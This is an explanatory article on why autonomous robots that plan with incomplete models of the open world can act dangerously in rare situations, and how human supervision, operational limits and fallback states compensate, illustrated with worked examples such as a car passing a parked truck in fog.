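# Autonomous robots in the open world: why approximate models fail in rare situations and how human supervision compensates

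## What does it mean for a robot to act on an approximate model of the open world?

An autonomous robot is a machine that works towards a goal by choosing its own actions, with no person directing each movement. Examples include Mars rovers, uncrewed vehicles that survey the sea floor, delivery robots in office buildings and self-driving cars. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) found no standard definition of autonomy in artificial intelligence, but found that a common working definition is the ability to make a plan and carry it out without human intervention, even when something unexpected happens.

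Where the robot works determines how hard that last condition is to meet. For a welding arm in a fenced factory cell, engineers decide which parts arrive, in what position and in what order. The lighting stays constant, and a switch on the gate stops the arm if anyone walks in. The engineers can write down nearly everything that could change the result of a weld. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, reported a general view that robotics had solved autonomy for repetitive tasks in fixed, simple environments like this one, but that it remained extremely hard in the changing real world.

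Roboticists use the term "open world" for an environment whose objects, events and conditions nobody can list in full before the robot starts work. On a street, for example, a mattress can fall off a van, or a police officer can wave traffic through a red light. On the sea floor, a lost fishing net can drift across a route that was clear a month earlier.

### A car behind a parked truck

To plan, a robot needs a description of its surroundings that it can use to compare actions before taking one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a model as an informative representation of a system that people build to describe, understand or predict its behavior. A model does not need to reproduce every detail. For example, a mathematical model of the atmosphere includes the physics that matters for weather forecasting and leaves out the rest.

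*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) explains a robot's model through a traffic scene. A self-driving car, with a person in the driver's seat, comes up behind a truck parked in its lane. The car can get around the truck only by using the oncoming lane, which the truck hides from the car's sensors. The car can stop, either to let traffic go by or to see whether the truck moves off. It can also edge out until it can see the oncoming lane, or go ahead and pass the truck.

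The standard vocabulary of planning fits this scene closely:

- A **state** is one complete description of the situation in the terms the model provides. In the simulated version of the scene it has three state features, meaning recorded properties: the car's position (five values), the position of an oncoming vehicle (four values, or "unknown"), and whether that vehicle has given way. That makes about fifty states in all.
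- An **action** is something the car can do in a state: stop, edge or go.
- A **transition probability** is the chance that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Edging reveals the oncoming lane if it was hidden; if the lane is already in view, edging moves the car forward with probability 0.5. Going always moves the car forward, and causes a crash if an oncoming vehicle occupies the same position.
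- A **cost** is a number attached to taking an action in a state. Each action here costs 1, and a crash costs a great deal more.
- A **policy** is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

The states, actions, transition probabilities and costs, together with a starting state and a goal, make up the **domain model**. A planner is the software that searches this model for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. For a policy π, the expected cost V of reaching the goal from a state s is

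V(s) = C(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

Here C is the cost of the action that the policy assigns to s, T is the probability that this action leads to the next state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. So the cost of finishing from s is the cost of the next action plus the average cost of finishing from the state it leads to.

An example with invented numbers shows the consequence. Suppose that passing the truck carries a penalty of 4 and a crash carries 1,000, and let p be the probability that a car is coming in the hidden lane. Going at once then has an expected penalty of about 4 + 1,000p. Edging out first adds 1 for the extra step and, if a car is coming, perhaps 5 for the wait, so its expected penalty is 5 + 5p. Going at once is better only if p is below about one in 1,000. If the model estimates p at one in 2,000, the expected penalties are 4.5 for going at once and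 5.0 for edging out, so the planner goes. If the true probability on this road is one in 50, the expected penalties are 24 and 5.1. The planner's arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the model's numbers, and errors in those numbers can lead it to choose the worse action.

An **approximate model** is a domain model that leaves out or misstates something that can affect the result of an action. In their simulation, Basich and colleagues tell the planner in advance how oncoming traffic will behave, which it could not know on a real street. Besides having wrong probabilities, a model can leave things out entirely. None of the fifty states includes a pedestrian, so a policy computed from them cannot account for a child stepping out from in front of the truck.

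### Robots that learn their policy from data

Many robots have no hand-written list of states. Instead, engineers train a neural network on recorded driving, or on demonstrations of a robot arm picking things up, to turn camera images directly into steering or arm movements. Such a robot may seem to have no model that could be wrong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could arise without any internal representation of it.

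There is now a mathematical reason to doubt this, at least for very capable systems. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof includes a procedure for extracting that model. The procedure gives the agent a series of choices between two goals, and each choice indicates which goal the agent is more likely to achieve. With enough choices, it is possible to estimate the environment's transition probabilities.

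The theorem also limits how far the estimate can be off. If an agent handles goals with up to n sub-goals, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, the error on a transition of probability P is at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). For an agent with no shortfall and n = 101, the error on an event with even odds is at most 0.07. For an event with a chance of one in a thousand, the limit is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so even an estimate of zero would satisfy it. As Richens and colleagues point out, an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may never have to learn some low-probability transitions.

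It is less clear how much of this applies to a car. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully and whose probabilities never change, and a street does not meet those conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their surroundings. But Richens and colleagues also showed that nobody can recover a useful model from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, and a network trained just to keep to its lane may be closer to that case. Zhu claims, more modestly, that a policy often has to capture the relevant parts of the environment implicitly to act well. A trained network gets that knowledge from its training data. If the recordings contain thousands of parked trucks but no child stepping out from in front of one,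 the network has a gap much like the one in the fifty-state model, and it is harder to find because there is no list of states to inspect.

### The argument in four steps

Basich and colleagues open their paper with a short argument about robots of all these kinds. Laid out in full, it runs:

1. Nobody can build a complete model of the open world.
2. A robot that works there must therefore rely on an approximate model.
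3. The model will not be adequate for every situation, so the robot will sometimes act alone where it is not competent to do so, and its behaviour may then be dangerous.
4. People nevertheless expect it to run safely over long deployments, so people have to supervise it, assist it and sometimes take over.

An incomplete model does harm only when its gaps change the result of an action and the robot runs into them. An office robot can do its job well with no record of the colour of the carpet. The longer a robot is deployed, the more likely it is to meet a gap that matters. If a situation that the model handles badly turns up once in 10,000 trips on average, a single trip is very unlikely to include it, but over 10,000 trips the chance of meeting it at least once is about 63 percent.

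The conclusion that people must supervise these robots is the most open to dispute. Basich and colleagues write that such systems "often rely" on human help, which describes practice but doesn't show that supervision is necessary. A developer could instead restrict the robot to conditions it handles well, give it a safe way to stop, or improve the model until the remaining gaps hardly ever matter. The conclusion also depends on the supervisor catching what the robot misses. For part of their method, Basich and colleagues explicitly assume that the person understands the robot well enough to prevent any action it cannot perform successfully.

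### Semi-autonomous systems and levels of autonomy

Zilberstein, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, had earlier proposed the term **semi-autonomous system** for a machine that can operate by itself under some conditions but may need human intervention to reach its goals. His examples include the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which gets trapped in tight corners and cannot climb stairs to reach another floor, and the Curiosity rover on Mars, which stops when its wheels meet too much resistance, reports to Earth and waits for instructions.

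A person can help such a machine by doing something it cannot do, such as carrying it upstairs, or by doing the same task more skilfully. A person may also understand the scene better. Zilberstein cites a 2012 talk by Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving car project. Thrun acknowledged that the technology of the time could not reliably handle a plastic bag blowing in front of the car, which the car can safely ignore, or a policeman signalling traffic to stop, whom it must obey.

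People rescue both the Roomba and the rover, but neither robot takes people into account when it plans. Zilberstein distinguishes them from systems that plan with human help in mind, such as a vacuum cleaner that texts its owner a request to be carried to the second floor. The car in the truck scene also plans with human help in mind. Basich and colleagues give it four **levels of autonomy**, each of which limits what the car may do alone and specifies the human involvement that the limit requires.

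| Level | The person's part | Behind the parked truck |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Has full control of the car | The driver steers round the truck |
| Verified autonomy | Approves each manoeuvre before it starts | The car proposes to pass and waits for a yes |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches, ready and able to take over | The car pulls out; the driver brakes if something is coming |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Need not be involved, but may be able to take control | The car passes while the driver reads |

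A person who takes control while the car is acting, as the driver does by braking in the supervised case, performs an override.

These levels differ from the car industry's numbered levels, which describe a whole driving system. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that, under the rules the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted in June 2026, a Level 3 system needs a driver who can take over when prompted, while Levels 4 and 5 operate without human supervision. Basich and colleagues instead assign a level to a single action in a single situation. Their car might edge out unsupervised but still need approval to go. Much of their paper concerns how the car can learn which level suits which case.

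Not every level of autonomy is practical in every situation. For the truck simulation, Basich and colleagues dropped verified autonomy because decisions follow one another within seconds, and requesting approval before each could be dangerous. Asking for approval makes more sense when the vehicle is stationary. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets an on-board or remote operator confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, but forbids that operator to drive it.

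### Limits on where a robot works, and what it does when stuck

Developers can also reduce the need for help by choosing the conditions in which the robot works. The **operational design domain** is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work without help. In the EU regulation, these include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A developer might begin with motorways in daylight and clear weather. Under safety guidance from the University of York, the developer should show that the vehicle operates safely within the chosen conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

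Such a boundary excludes some situations but still leaves an open-ended range of them. A domain of dry city streets in daylight excludes snow and darkness, but it still includes the parked truck, the traffic behind it and whoever may step out from in front of it. The boundary also does not always match the conditions where the vehicle drives. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses a separate term, "target operational domain", for the real conditions a vehicle may meet in service, and notes that some of them may lie outside the design domain. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the 2026 UN rules require manufacturers to report operation outside the domain.

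When the robot cannot continue and no help has come, it needs a **fallback state**. For cars, the EU regulation calls this a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A UN working-group text summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists several options, including stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. An underwater vehicle can surface. In safe mode, Curiosity keeps its battery charged, stays in contact with Earth and waits for engineers to send a new plan.

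Zilberstein judges a fallback by whether it keeps the robot in a live state, meaning that the robot can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary. A rover waiting in safe mode is in a live state. A rover that has drained its battery and cannot recharge is at a dead end, because it can no longer reach its goal whatever instructions Earth sends. Zilberstein wants robots to plan first to stay in a live state and only then to reach the goal efficiently, and he wants this to hold even when people respond late or make mistakes. Stopping does not always pass this test, because a car that halts halfway past the truck is standing in the oncoming lane.

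## Why can a model of an unstructured environment not be complete?

The argument of Basich and colleagues begins with the claim that a complete model of the open world is infeasible. That could mean any of the following:

- Nobody can list all the conditions on which the success of an action depends.
- A model that did list them would be too large for a planner to use.
- The world changes after engineers build the model, so even a complete model would not stay complete.

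The claims need different evidence and suggest different remedies. Faster computers and better planners help if the problem is size, and the robot can update its model as it works if the problem is change. Neither remedy helps much with a condition that nobody thought of.

### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

*Circumscription*, a 1980 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy, calls the difficulty of listing every condition for an action to succeed the **qualification problem**. McCarthy had earlier proposed a program that would store common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do. Such a program might need a rule for crossing a river by rowboat, which works only if the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

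McCarthy illustrates this with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. An imagined "dunce" suggests walking upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter. When you tell him the solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. You can rule out each objection by adding a sentence to the puzzle, but he can always raise another.

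This gives a reason to think that nobody can tell when the list of conditions is finished. That conclusion is weaker than a proof that the list is infinite, but it is still serious for an engineer who has to vouch for a robot.

McCarthy argues that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider possibilities such as sea monsters, let alone how likely they are. This is his answer to the objection that a model with probabilities can ignore sea monsters because they are very improbable. Similarly, the fifty-state model of the parked truck has no state that includes a pedestrian, so it can't assign one even a low probability.

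McCarthy's own remedy, circumscription, lets a program act without a complete list of what could prevent the action. It is a formal rule by which the program assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If nothing in those facts implies a problem such as missing oars, the program concludes that the boat is usable. If someone then adds that the boat leaks, the conclusion no longer follows. McCarthy thought this inference was legitimate in a puzzle, where convention excludes unmentioned objects, but only conjecture on a real river bank.

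The qualification problem has two close relatives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes with everyday examples:

- The **frame problem** is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged. Someone who types "c" and then "a" relies on the second keystroke not erasing the first letter.
- The **ramification problem** is how to represent an action's indirect effects. A person who walks into a room brings their shirt in too. If a suitcase has two locks, opening one opens the suitcase only if the other is already open.
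- The **qualification problem** is how to represent everything that must hold for the action to work. Turning the ignition key starts a car, but with an open-ended set of exceptions.

For a fixed set of features, logicians can solve the frame problem by listing what each action leaves unchanged, or by assuming by default that nothing changes without a cause. Indirect effects take more work, but they can also be derived from rules that connect the features. The qualification problem is harder because an action may depend on a missing condition that involves a feature outside the set. Default rules let a designer add an exception without rewriting the rule, but only after someone has thought of the exception.

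### Models too large to plan with

Even if a designer could list every relevant condition, each yes-or-no feature would double the number of states, because every state splits into one where the feature holds and one where it doesn't. With n features there are 2ⁿ states, so twenty features give 1,048,576 states and forty give about 1.1 trillion. A table that uses one byte per state to record the chosen action would need about a megabyte for twenty features, more than a terabyte for forty, and over a trillion terabytes for eighty.

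The number of states in the truck scene grows in the same way. If the model also records whether a pedestrian is present, its 50 states become 100. If it instead records which of the five road positions the pedestrian occupies, or that no pedestrian is present, they become 300. Adding a second pedestrian in the same way raises the total to 1,800.

These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because modern planners rarely build the whole table. They represent each action by the few features it affects and search only the states a promising plan might reach. In *Model-Lite Planning for Autonomy in the presence of Humans*, a talk from around 2010, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati reported that planners had once taken minutes to produce plans of six to ten actions but, after about a decade of progress, could produce hundred-action plans in seconds.

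Robot planning has progressed fastest where the planner could take the facts as known. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that uncertainty makes the search for a plan much larger. If a robot faces m unknown facts, each with k possible values, and can choose among b actions at each of d steps, planning directly under that uncertainty takes work proportional to (b·kᵐ)ᵈ. With ten yes-or-no unknowns and five steps, the uncertainty multiplies the work by 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion. Planning separately for each combination of guesses takes work proportional to kᵐ·bᵈ, which reduces the multiplier to 1,024, but the work still doubles with every extra yes-or-no unknown.

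So designers leave features out on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually describe a planning problem with a small set of variables they consider important, much as a statistician chooses variables for a model. There seems to be no systematic account of how to make that choice, according to the entry. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral thesis on robots that combine learned models with explicit planning, explains that the choice is hard because the designer must decide which distinctions matter before knowing what anyone will ask the robot to do. A description of a room that is adequate for one instruction may lack an attribute needed for the next.

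### A world that changes after the model is built

Even a model that was complete and compact when engineers finished it would become outdated as road crews moved lanes and residents moved furniture. The robot also changes its surroundings. After it carries a ball across a garden, the map it used to find the ball is wrong.

One of Quartey's systems, REALM, deals with changes of this last kind. It keeps a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, predicts how a planned movement will alter it, and updates the affected objects so that the next instruction starts from the new state. Quartey tested it on a sequence of two instructions in a garden scene. The updates were predictions, and he notes that a deployed robot would have to check them against observation. If an object slips from the gripper, an unchecked update adds a new error to the reconstruction, and later plans will be based on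 that error.

Change is easier to deal with than a condition the model doesn't list, because the robot can often look again. This only helps if the change is within view, the robot looks in time, and the model has a feature the robot can use to record the change.

### Planning with a model that is known to be incomplete

Much planning software relies on the **closed-world assumption**, which treats anything missing from the model as missing from the world. In classical planning, the initial state lists the true facts, and the planner takes every unlisted fact to be false.

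As Kambhampati describes it, traditional planning assumes complete descriptions of the actions, complete knowledge of what the user wants, and a full list of objects at the start. Planners that use probabilities similarly assume that the probabilities are known. Quartey points out that using a finite map means assuming a closed world only when the map's contents are treated as a complete account of what matters.

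Kambhampati considered it a mistake to wait for a complete model, whether from machine learning or a patient expert, because the model "may never become complete". In his alternative, which he called model-lite planning, the planner works with a partial model and accounts for its gaps.

*Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) describes a search-and-rescue robot that had to reach the end of a hallway by a deadline. Rooms on either side might contain injured people, represented in the trials by coloured boxes. A planner that assumes a closed world sends the robot straight down the hallway, because its model contains no injured people. A robot that tries to sense everything before planning cannot tell when to stop, because nobody knows how many objects there are. A plan with a branch for every contingency is impractical even when the possibilities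 are limited, and in this case they were unlimited.

Their solution was a goal that depends on objects the robot has not yet found. If a room contains an injured person, the robot earns a reward for reporting that person. The planner provisionally assumes that there is one, weighs the reward against the effort of looking, and replans when the sensors return a result. This works well for injured people because the human commander has told the robot that there may be some.

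*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) presents a different method for incomplete knowledge of actions. The designer marks conditions and effects that an action might have. For example, the designer may suspect that a gripper has an internal fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls. K marks give 2ᴷ candidate models, and a plan's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it succeeds.

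The worked example is a two-step plan with three marks, each of which may or may not hold, so there are eight candidate models. The first step reaches the goal unless it needs a condition that is false at the start. In that case, the second step might still reach the goal. The third mark, a possible side effect of the second step, does not affect the result. If all eight models are equally likely, the plan fails in two of them and its robustness is 3/4. If the designer thinks it 90 percent likely that the first step needs the missing condition, the chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and robustness falls to 0.55.

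Nguyen and colleagues explain why a condition missing from the model differs from random failure. Trying again improves the chance of success if a gripper fails at random, but if a fault prevents it from lifting heavy balls, every attempt on a heavy ball will fail. A robot whose model treats this fault as random will therefore plan retries that cannot work.

The method assumes that the true model is one of the candidates. It covers doubts that the designer can name, such as the suspect gripper, but does not help against McCarthy's dunce. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that detailed, complete models are feasible in some fields, such as NASA mission planning and factory-floor planning. The claim that nobody can list the conditions therefore applies to open environments, not to planning problems in general.

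### Does the robot need a complete model?

A robot that has sensors and can replan might need only a model that is sufficient for its task, in which case it would hardly matter that a complete model is impossible. People already act this way when they row across a river. They don't check the rowlocks first, and if an oar is missing, they notice and do something else.

Quartey's PACTS system learns skills that produce both movements and predictions of their effects, such as "the door is open". In a simulated task, the system had opened a door and begun to line up a block when an adversarial disturbance closed the door. The plan did not include this event, but the system detected from its updated estimates that the door was shut, made a new plan, reopened the door and finished the task.

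The recovery was possible because the model already had a feature for whether the door was open. People define these features by hand, and Quartey lists an incomplete or badly chosen set among the causes of brittle planning. Feedback works well for correcting the value of an existing feature, but it helps much less when the model lacks the feature, as with the retries on the faulty gripper.

Replanning also works only if the robot can still reach the goal. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a robot that goes through an unfamiliar door to see what is behind it and then cannot reopen the door from the other side. The error must also be detected. If someone asks for a chicken burger and the robot heats a fish burger, each movement succeeds, so nothing triggers a new plan.

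The objection therefore holds for errors that are visible and reversible and that the model can represent. These are probably most of the errors in a day's work, so an incomplete model can be very useful. But the model is still incomplete, and the objection does not show whether the remaining errors are harmless.

### Can learned models fill the gaps?

Another objection is that the qualification problem arises only when people write rules, because a neural network trained on text or video contains no list of conditions to complete. McCarthy had nothing comparable to today's foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. When asked about rowboats, these models can mention leaks and missing oars, though no engineer entered those conditions.

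But a network without a list can still have gaps. The theorem of Richens and colleagues allows even a very capable agent to be badly wrong about rare events. A plan based on a language model also may not take into account everything the model could produce when asked. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) studies household tasks with hidden objects and ambiguous instructions. It argues that planners that rely on language models rest on implicit and unverified hypotheses about the world, and can fail catastrophically when these are wrong. In the paper's system, a language model generates several possible states of the home and several possible goals, and a probabilistic planner updates the likelihood of each as observations arrive.

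Xiao and colleagues went further with a system called HUME, which also covers unknown effects of actions. The robot starts with a map of rooms and large furniture and a set of actions with known conditions and effects. Suppose someone asks it to serve a heated chicken burger on the coffee table. HUME then works as follows:

1. It translates the request into a logical goal and compares that goal with the model. The model contains no burger, no property "chicken" and no action that makes food hot.
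2. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the experiments, generates a hypothesis for each gap: there is a burger in the refrigerator, it is a chicken burger, and the microwave will heat it. Most hypotheses come with a condition for checking them, such as holding the burger in front of the camera.
3. A conventional planner produces a plan that includes the checks. An action that involves an unverified object costs 10 instead of 1, which favours plans that check early.
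4. A model that processes both images and text judges from the camera images whether each hypothesis is true. If one is false, HUME records that, generates another and plans again.

In one demonstration, a robot had to set an unfamiliar microwave to defrost for 40 seconds. The system's first hypothesis was that each button press added ten seconds. The display showed that each press added five, so the system corrected the button's effect in its model and set the time to 40 seconds.

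Xiao and colleagues compared this design with versions that had no hypotheses, or that treated hypotheses as facts. They tested each version with a conventional planner and with a language model as the planner. The tests took place in a simulated block world with unlabelled appliances, in simulated homes, and in a real home, where each version made 15 attempts. The success rates were:

| Planner | Treatment of missing knowledge | Block world | Simulated homes | Real home |
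|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | No hypotheses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Conventional | Hypotheses taken as facts | 42% | 65% | 27% |
| Conventional | Hypotheses checked | 87% | 82% | 93% |
| Language model | No hypotheses | 28% | 31% | 27% |
| Language model | Hypotheses taken as facts | 36% | 49% | 27% |
| Language model | Hypotheses checked | 69% | 57% | 87% |

With no hypotheses, the conventional planner never succeeded, because the goals referred to things that its model did not contain. In the simulated homes, plausible guesses alone produced most of the improvement. In the real home, where the researchers had placed similar-looking objects as distractors, unchecked guesses succeeded in only 4 of 15 attempts, and checking raised that to 14 of 15 with the conventional planner. These results measure only planning, because the researchers repeated failed movements until they worked and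 reset the scene by hand when the robot dropped something.

HUME is strong evidence that a robot can extend its own model, but only with concepts that someone names in a request. It generates hypotheses about burgers because someone asked for a burger, and nothing in that request would lead it to a hypothesis about a wet kitchen floor. Its checks can also be wrong, as when it classified a fish burger as chicken. Foundation models do not yet produce reliable probabilities for their guesses, so HUME marks each hypothesis only as true, false or unknown. Xiao and colleagues say this can make it too optimistic where risk matters.

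Quartey counts information as relevant if it can affect the outcome, whether or not the instruction mentions it. A robot told to move a book to the sofa may identify both correctly and still fail because another object blocks its grasp. He suggests using such failures as a prompt to extend the model. Repeated failure to find a grasp could make the robot inspect the space around the book, and an unexpected effect could reveal a property missing from the description of the action. The robot should also distinguish between not having seen an object and having evidence that it is absent. Quartey proposes testing these abilities with tasks from which researchers have deliberately left out something relevant. This is a research plan, and none of the three systems in the thesis can yet detect that its model is insufficient.

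### Which of the claims hold?

Every kind of model becomes outdated as the environment changes, since a trained network reflects the period when its data was recorded, just as a map reflects the day of the survey. How much damage this does depends on how quickly the robot can observe and record the change.

A model's size is an obstacle only because planning with a larger model takes more computation. Better planners can already handle much larger models than earlier ones could, and this will probably continue to improve. Size explains why designers choose to leave things out, but it does not show that they must always leave out the same things.

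The claim about unlisted conditions fails for a factory cell, where engineers control what comes in. A weaker claim holds for streets, homes and sea floors, where nobody can show that the list is complete. HUME and similar systems reduce what a designer has to supply in advance, but they provide no test for whether anything relevant is still missing. The weaker claim is enough for Basich and colleagues to conclude that a robot in the open world relies on an approximate model. It doesn't establish how often the missing part will matter, which depends on the robot, the place and the task.

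## How does a gap in the model become a dangerous action?

Many gaps in a robot's model are harmless. The dangerous ones make a harmful action look cheaper to the planner than a safe one.

### Kinds of gap

If a model lacks a state feature, the planner may treat two different situations as the same. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them, and its model doesn't record which kind each door is. If half the doors in a building are push doors, the model's best estimate is that the robot will succeed in opening any given door half the time. That estimate is wrong for every door, because the robot can always open the push doors and never the pull doors.

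Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, simulated a college campus delivery robot whose model had gaps like this. The model recorded whether a door was open and how much traffic there was at a crosswalk, but not the door's size, how it opened or the visibility at the crosswalk. The robot's actual costs stayed well above its predicted costs. In a version that could add missing features to the model, the two became almost identical.

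A model may also omit a possible outcome of an action. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot on a sidewalk beside a street. The robot has a 10 percent chance of sliding into the street when it moves at high speed and a 2 percent chance at low speed. If the model leaves out sliding, the planner has no reason to choose the lower speed. The plan also doesn't cover what to do in the street, so a robot that slides there has to stop and compute a new plan while still in the street.

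Even if a model includes the right features and outcomes, its probabilities may be wrong. In one simulation by Basich and colleagues, the planner's model gives an attempt to overtake an obstruction a 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 probability of success, depending on the number of lanes. If the true probability on the widest road were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the car would need two attempts on average instead of 1.25. This error matters little if a failed attempt only wastes time, but an equally large error in the probability of a crash could be fatal.

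A model can also predict the result of an action correctly but assign no penalty to the harm. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules but drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. This is the best policy if the model counts only travel time. Better sensors would not necessarily help, because a robot can observe a scratch it has made on a wall and still have no information that anyone objects to it.

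Saisubramanian and colleagues call such results **negative side effects**, which are undesired effects that occur alongside the intended ones. They range from mild to safety-critical, and may be reversible or permanent, common or rare. Some are unavoidable, for example if every road to the destination has puddles. A side effect that stops the robot from finishing its task is relatively easy to identify, but designers often miss one that leaves the task unaffected. They may not think of it, may test the robot in a different setting from the one where it will work, or may not know what its users care about.

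Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method for handling side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous. The robot learns a penalty for these effects from people's feedback, then reduces them as far as it can without its performance on the main task falling by more than a set limit. The researchers consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical effects because the main task still takes priority.

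Finally, the robot's sensors may be unable to detect a hazard. Basich and colleagues mention black ice on a sidewalk and an obstacle hidden by dense fog. Adding a feature for ice to the model does not solve this, because the robot cannot tell from its own sensors whether ice is present. It has to get that information from another source, such as a weather report or a person, or plan with an average probability of ice.

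Some gaps make a robot too cautious. In Boston, seagulls standing in the street stopped self-driving cars programmed not to run into obstacles. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the cars' model did not include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds into moving, and the developers later added it.

### Passing a truck in fog

A model can be accurate on average and still lead to a dangerous action, as an example with invented numbers shows. A car is again waiting behind a parked truck. Passing has a penalty of 1, waiting for a clear view has a penalty of 6, and a crash has a penalty of 100. The chance of a crash while passing is normally 1 percent but rises to 30 percent in fog. One pass in 1,000 happens in fog, and the model has no feature for fog.

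The model can at best average over all passes, which gives a crash probability of 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.30, or about 1.03 percent.

| | What the model predicts | True figures in clear air | True figures in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash when passing | 1.03% | 1% | 30% |
| Expected cost of passing | 2.03 | 2 | 31 |
| Cost of waiting | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cheaper action | Pass | Pass | Wait |

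Passing has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a crash is below 5 percent. The model's estimate is well under that limit, so the car always passes, even in fog, when the true risk is about thirty times the estimate. Averaged over all passes, the estimate is off by only about 0.06 percentage points.

The average cost hardly reveals the problem either. A car that always passes has an average cost of 2.029 per truck, compared with 2.004 for a car that waits in fog and otherwise passes. The difference is about 1 percent, although the first car takes a 30 percent risk of crashing every time there is fog.

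With these numbers, most crashes still happen in clear air because clear air is so common. A million passes would include about 10,000 crashes in clear air and 300 in fog. If engineers cut the risk in clear air to one in 100,000 while the risk in fog stays the same, a million passes would include about 10 crashes in clear air and 300 in fog. As a robot gets better at ordinary situations, a larger share of the remaining harm comes from rare ones.

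### How much can an inaccurate model cost?

A theorem called the **simulation lemma** limits how far a model's errors can distort its estimate of a policy. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, in work on reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from rewards. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version that can be written as

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ρ / (1 − γ) + γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

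The lemma uses rewards between 0 and 1 at each step instead of costs. The symbols mean:

- V(s) is the true value of a policy from state s, meaning the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less.
- V̂(s) is the value that the model predicts for the same policy.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ).
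- ρ is a limit on the model's error in the expected reward, and it must hold in every state.
- ε is a limit on the model's error in the next-state probabilities, and it must also hold in every state. To measure the error in one state, take the difference between the true and predicted probability of each possible next state, ignore the signs, and add the differences up.

The same model error matters more when the robot plans further ahead. Suppose the rewards are exactly right and ε is 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 10 and the lemma limits the error to 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100 and the limit is 99, which is almost no guarantee.

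Lobel and Parr showed that the original limit is higher than necessary in cases like the second. Its proof adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, so the shares can total more than 100%. By tracking how much the true and predicted probabilities still overlap, they derived the tightest possible limit, about 50 in this case. They also noted that if a planner finds the best policy for the model, that policy's true value falls short of the best achievable value by at most twice the limit.

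The lemma gives no protection in the fog example because ε must be at least as large as the model's error in the worst state. The lemma requires the true and modelled environments to have the same states, so we split the state behind the truck into a clear one and a foggy one, with the model predicting a 1.03 percent crash risk in both. In fog, the model's probabilities of a crash and of a safe pass are each off by about 0.29, so ε is at least 0.58. The model's average error over all passes is about 0.0012, roughly 500 times smaller.

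With γ = 0.9, using the average as ε would give a limit of about 0.05 out of 10. The correct ε gives 26 in the original formula, which is useless as a limit because the loss can't exceed 10. Even the tightest limit is about 7.2. These are upper limits, so the real loss could be much smaller, but the lemma doesn't guarantee that.

Another version of the lemma uses average error and, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adds a second term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. A small average error is therefore reassuring only if the robot acts much like the policy that collected the data. Even then, it is reassuring only about average performance, which was not the problem in the fog example.

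### Why models are worst in rare situations

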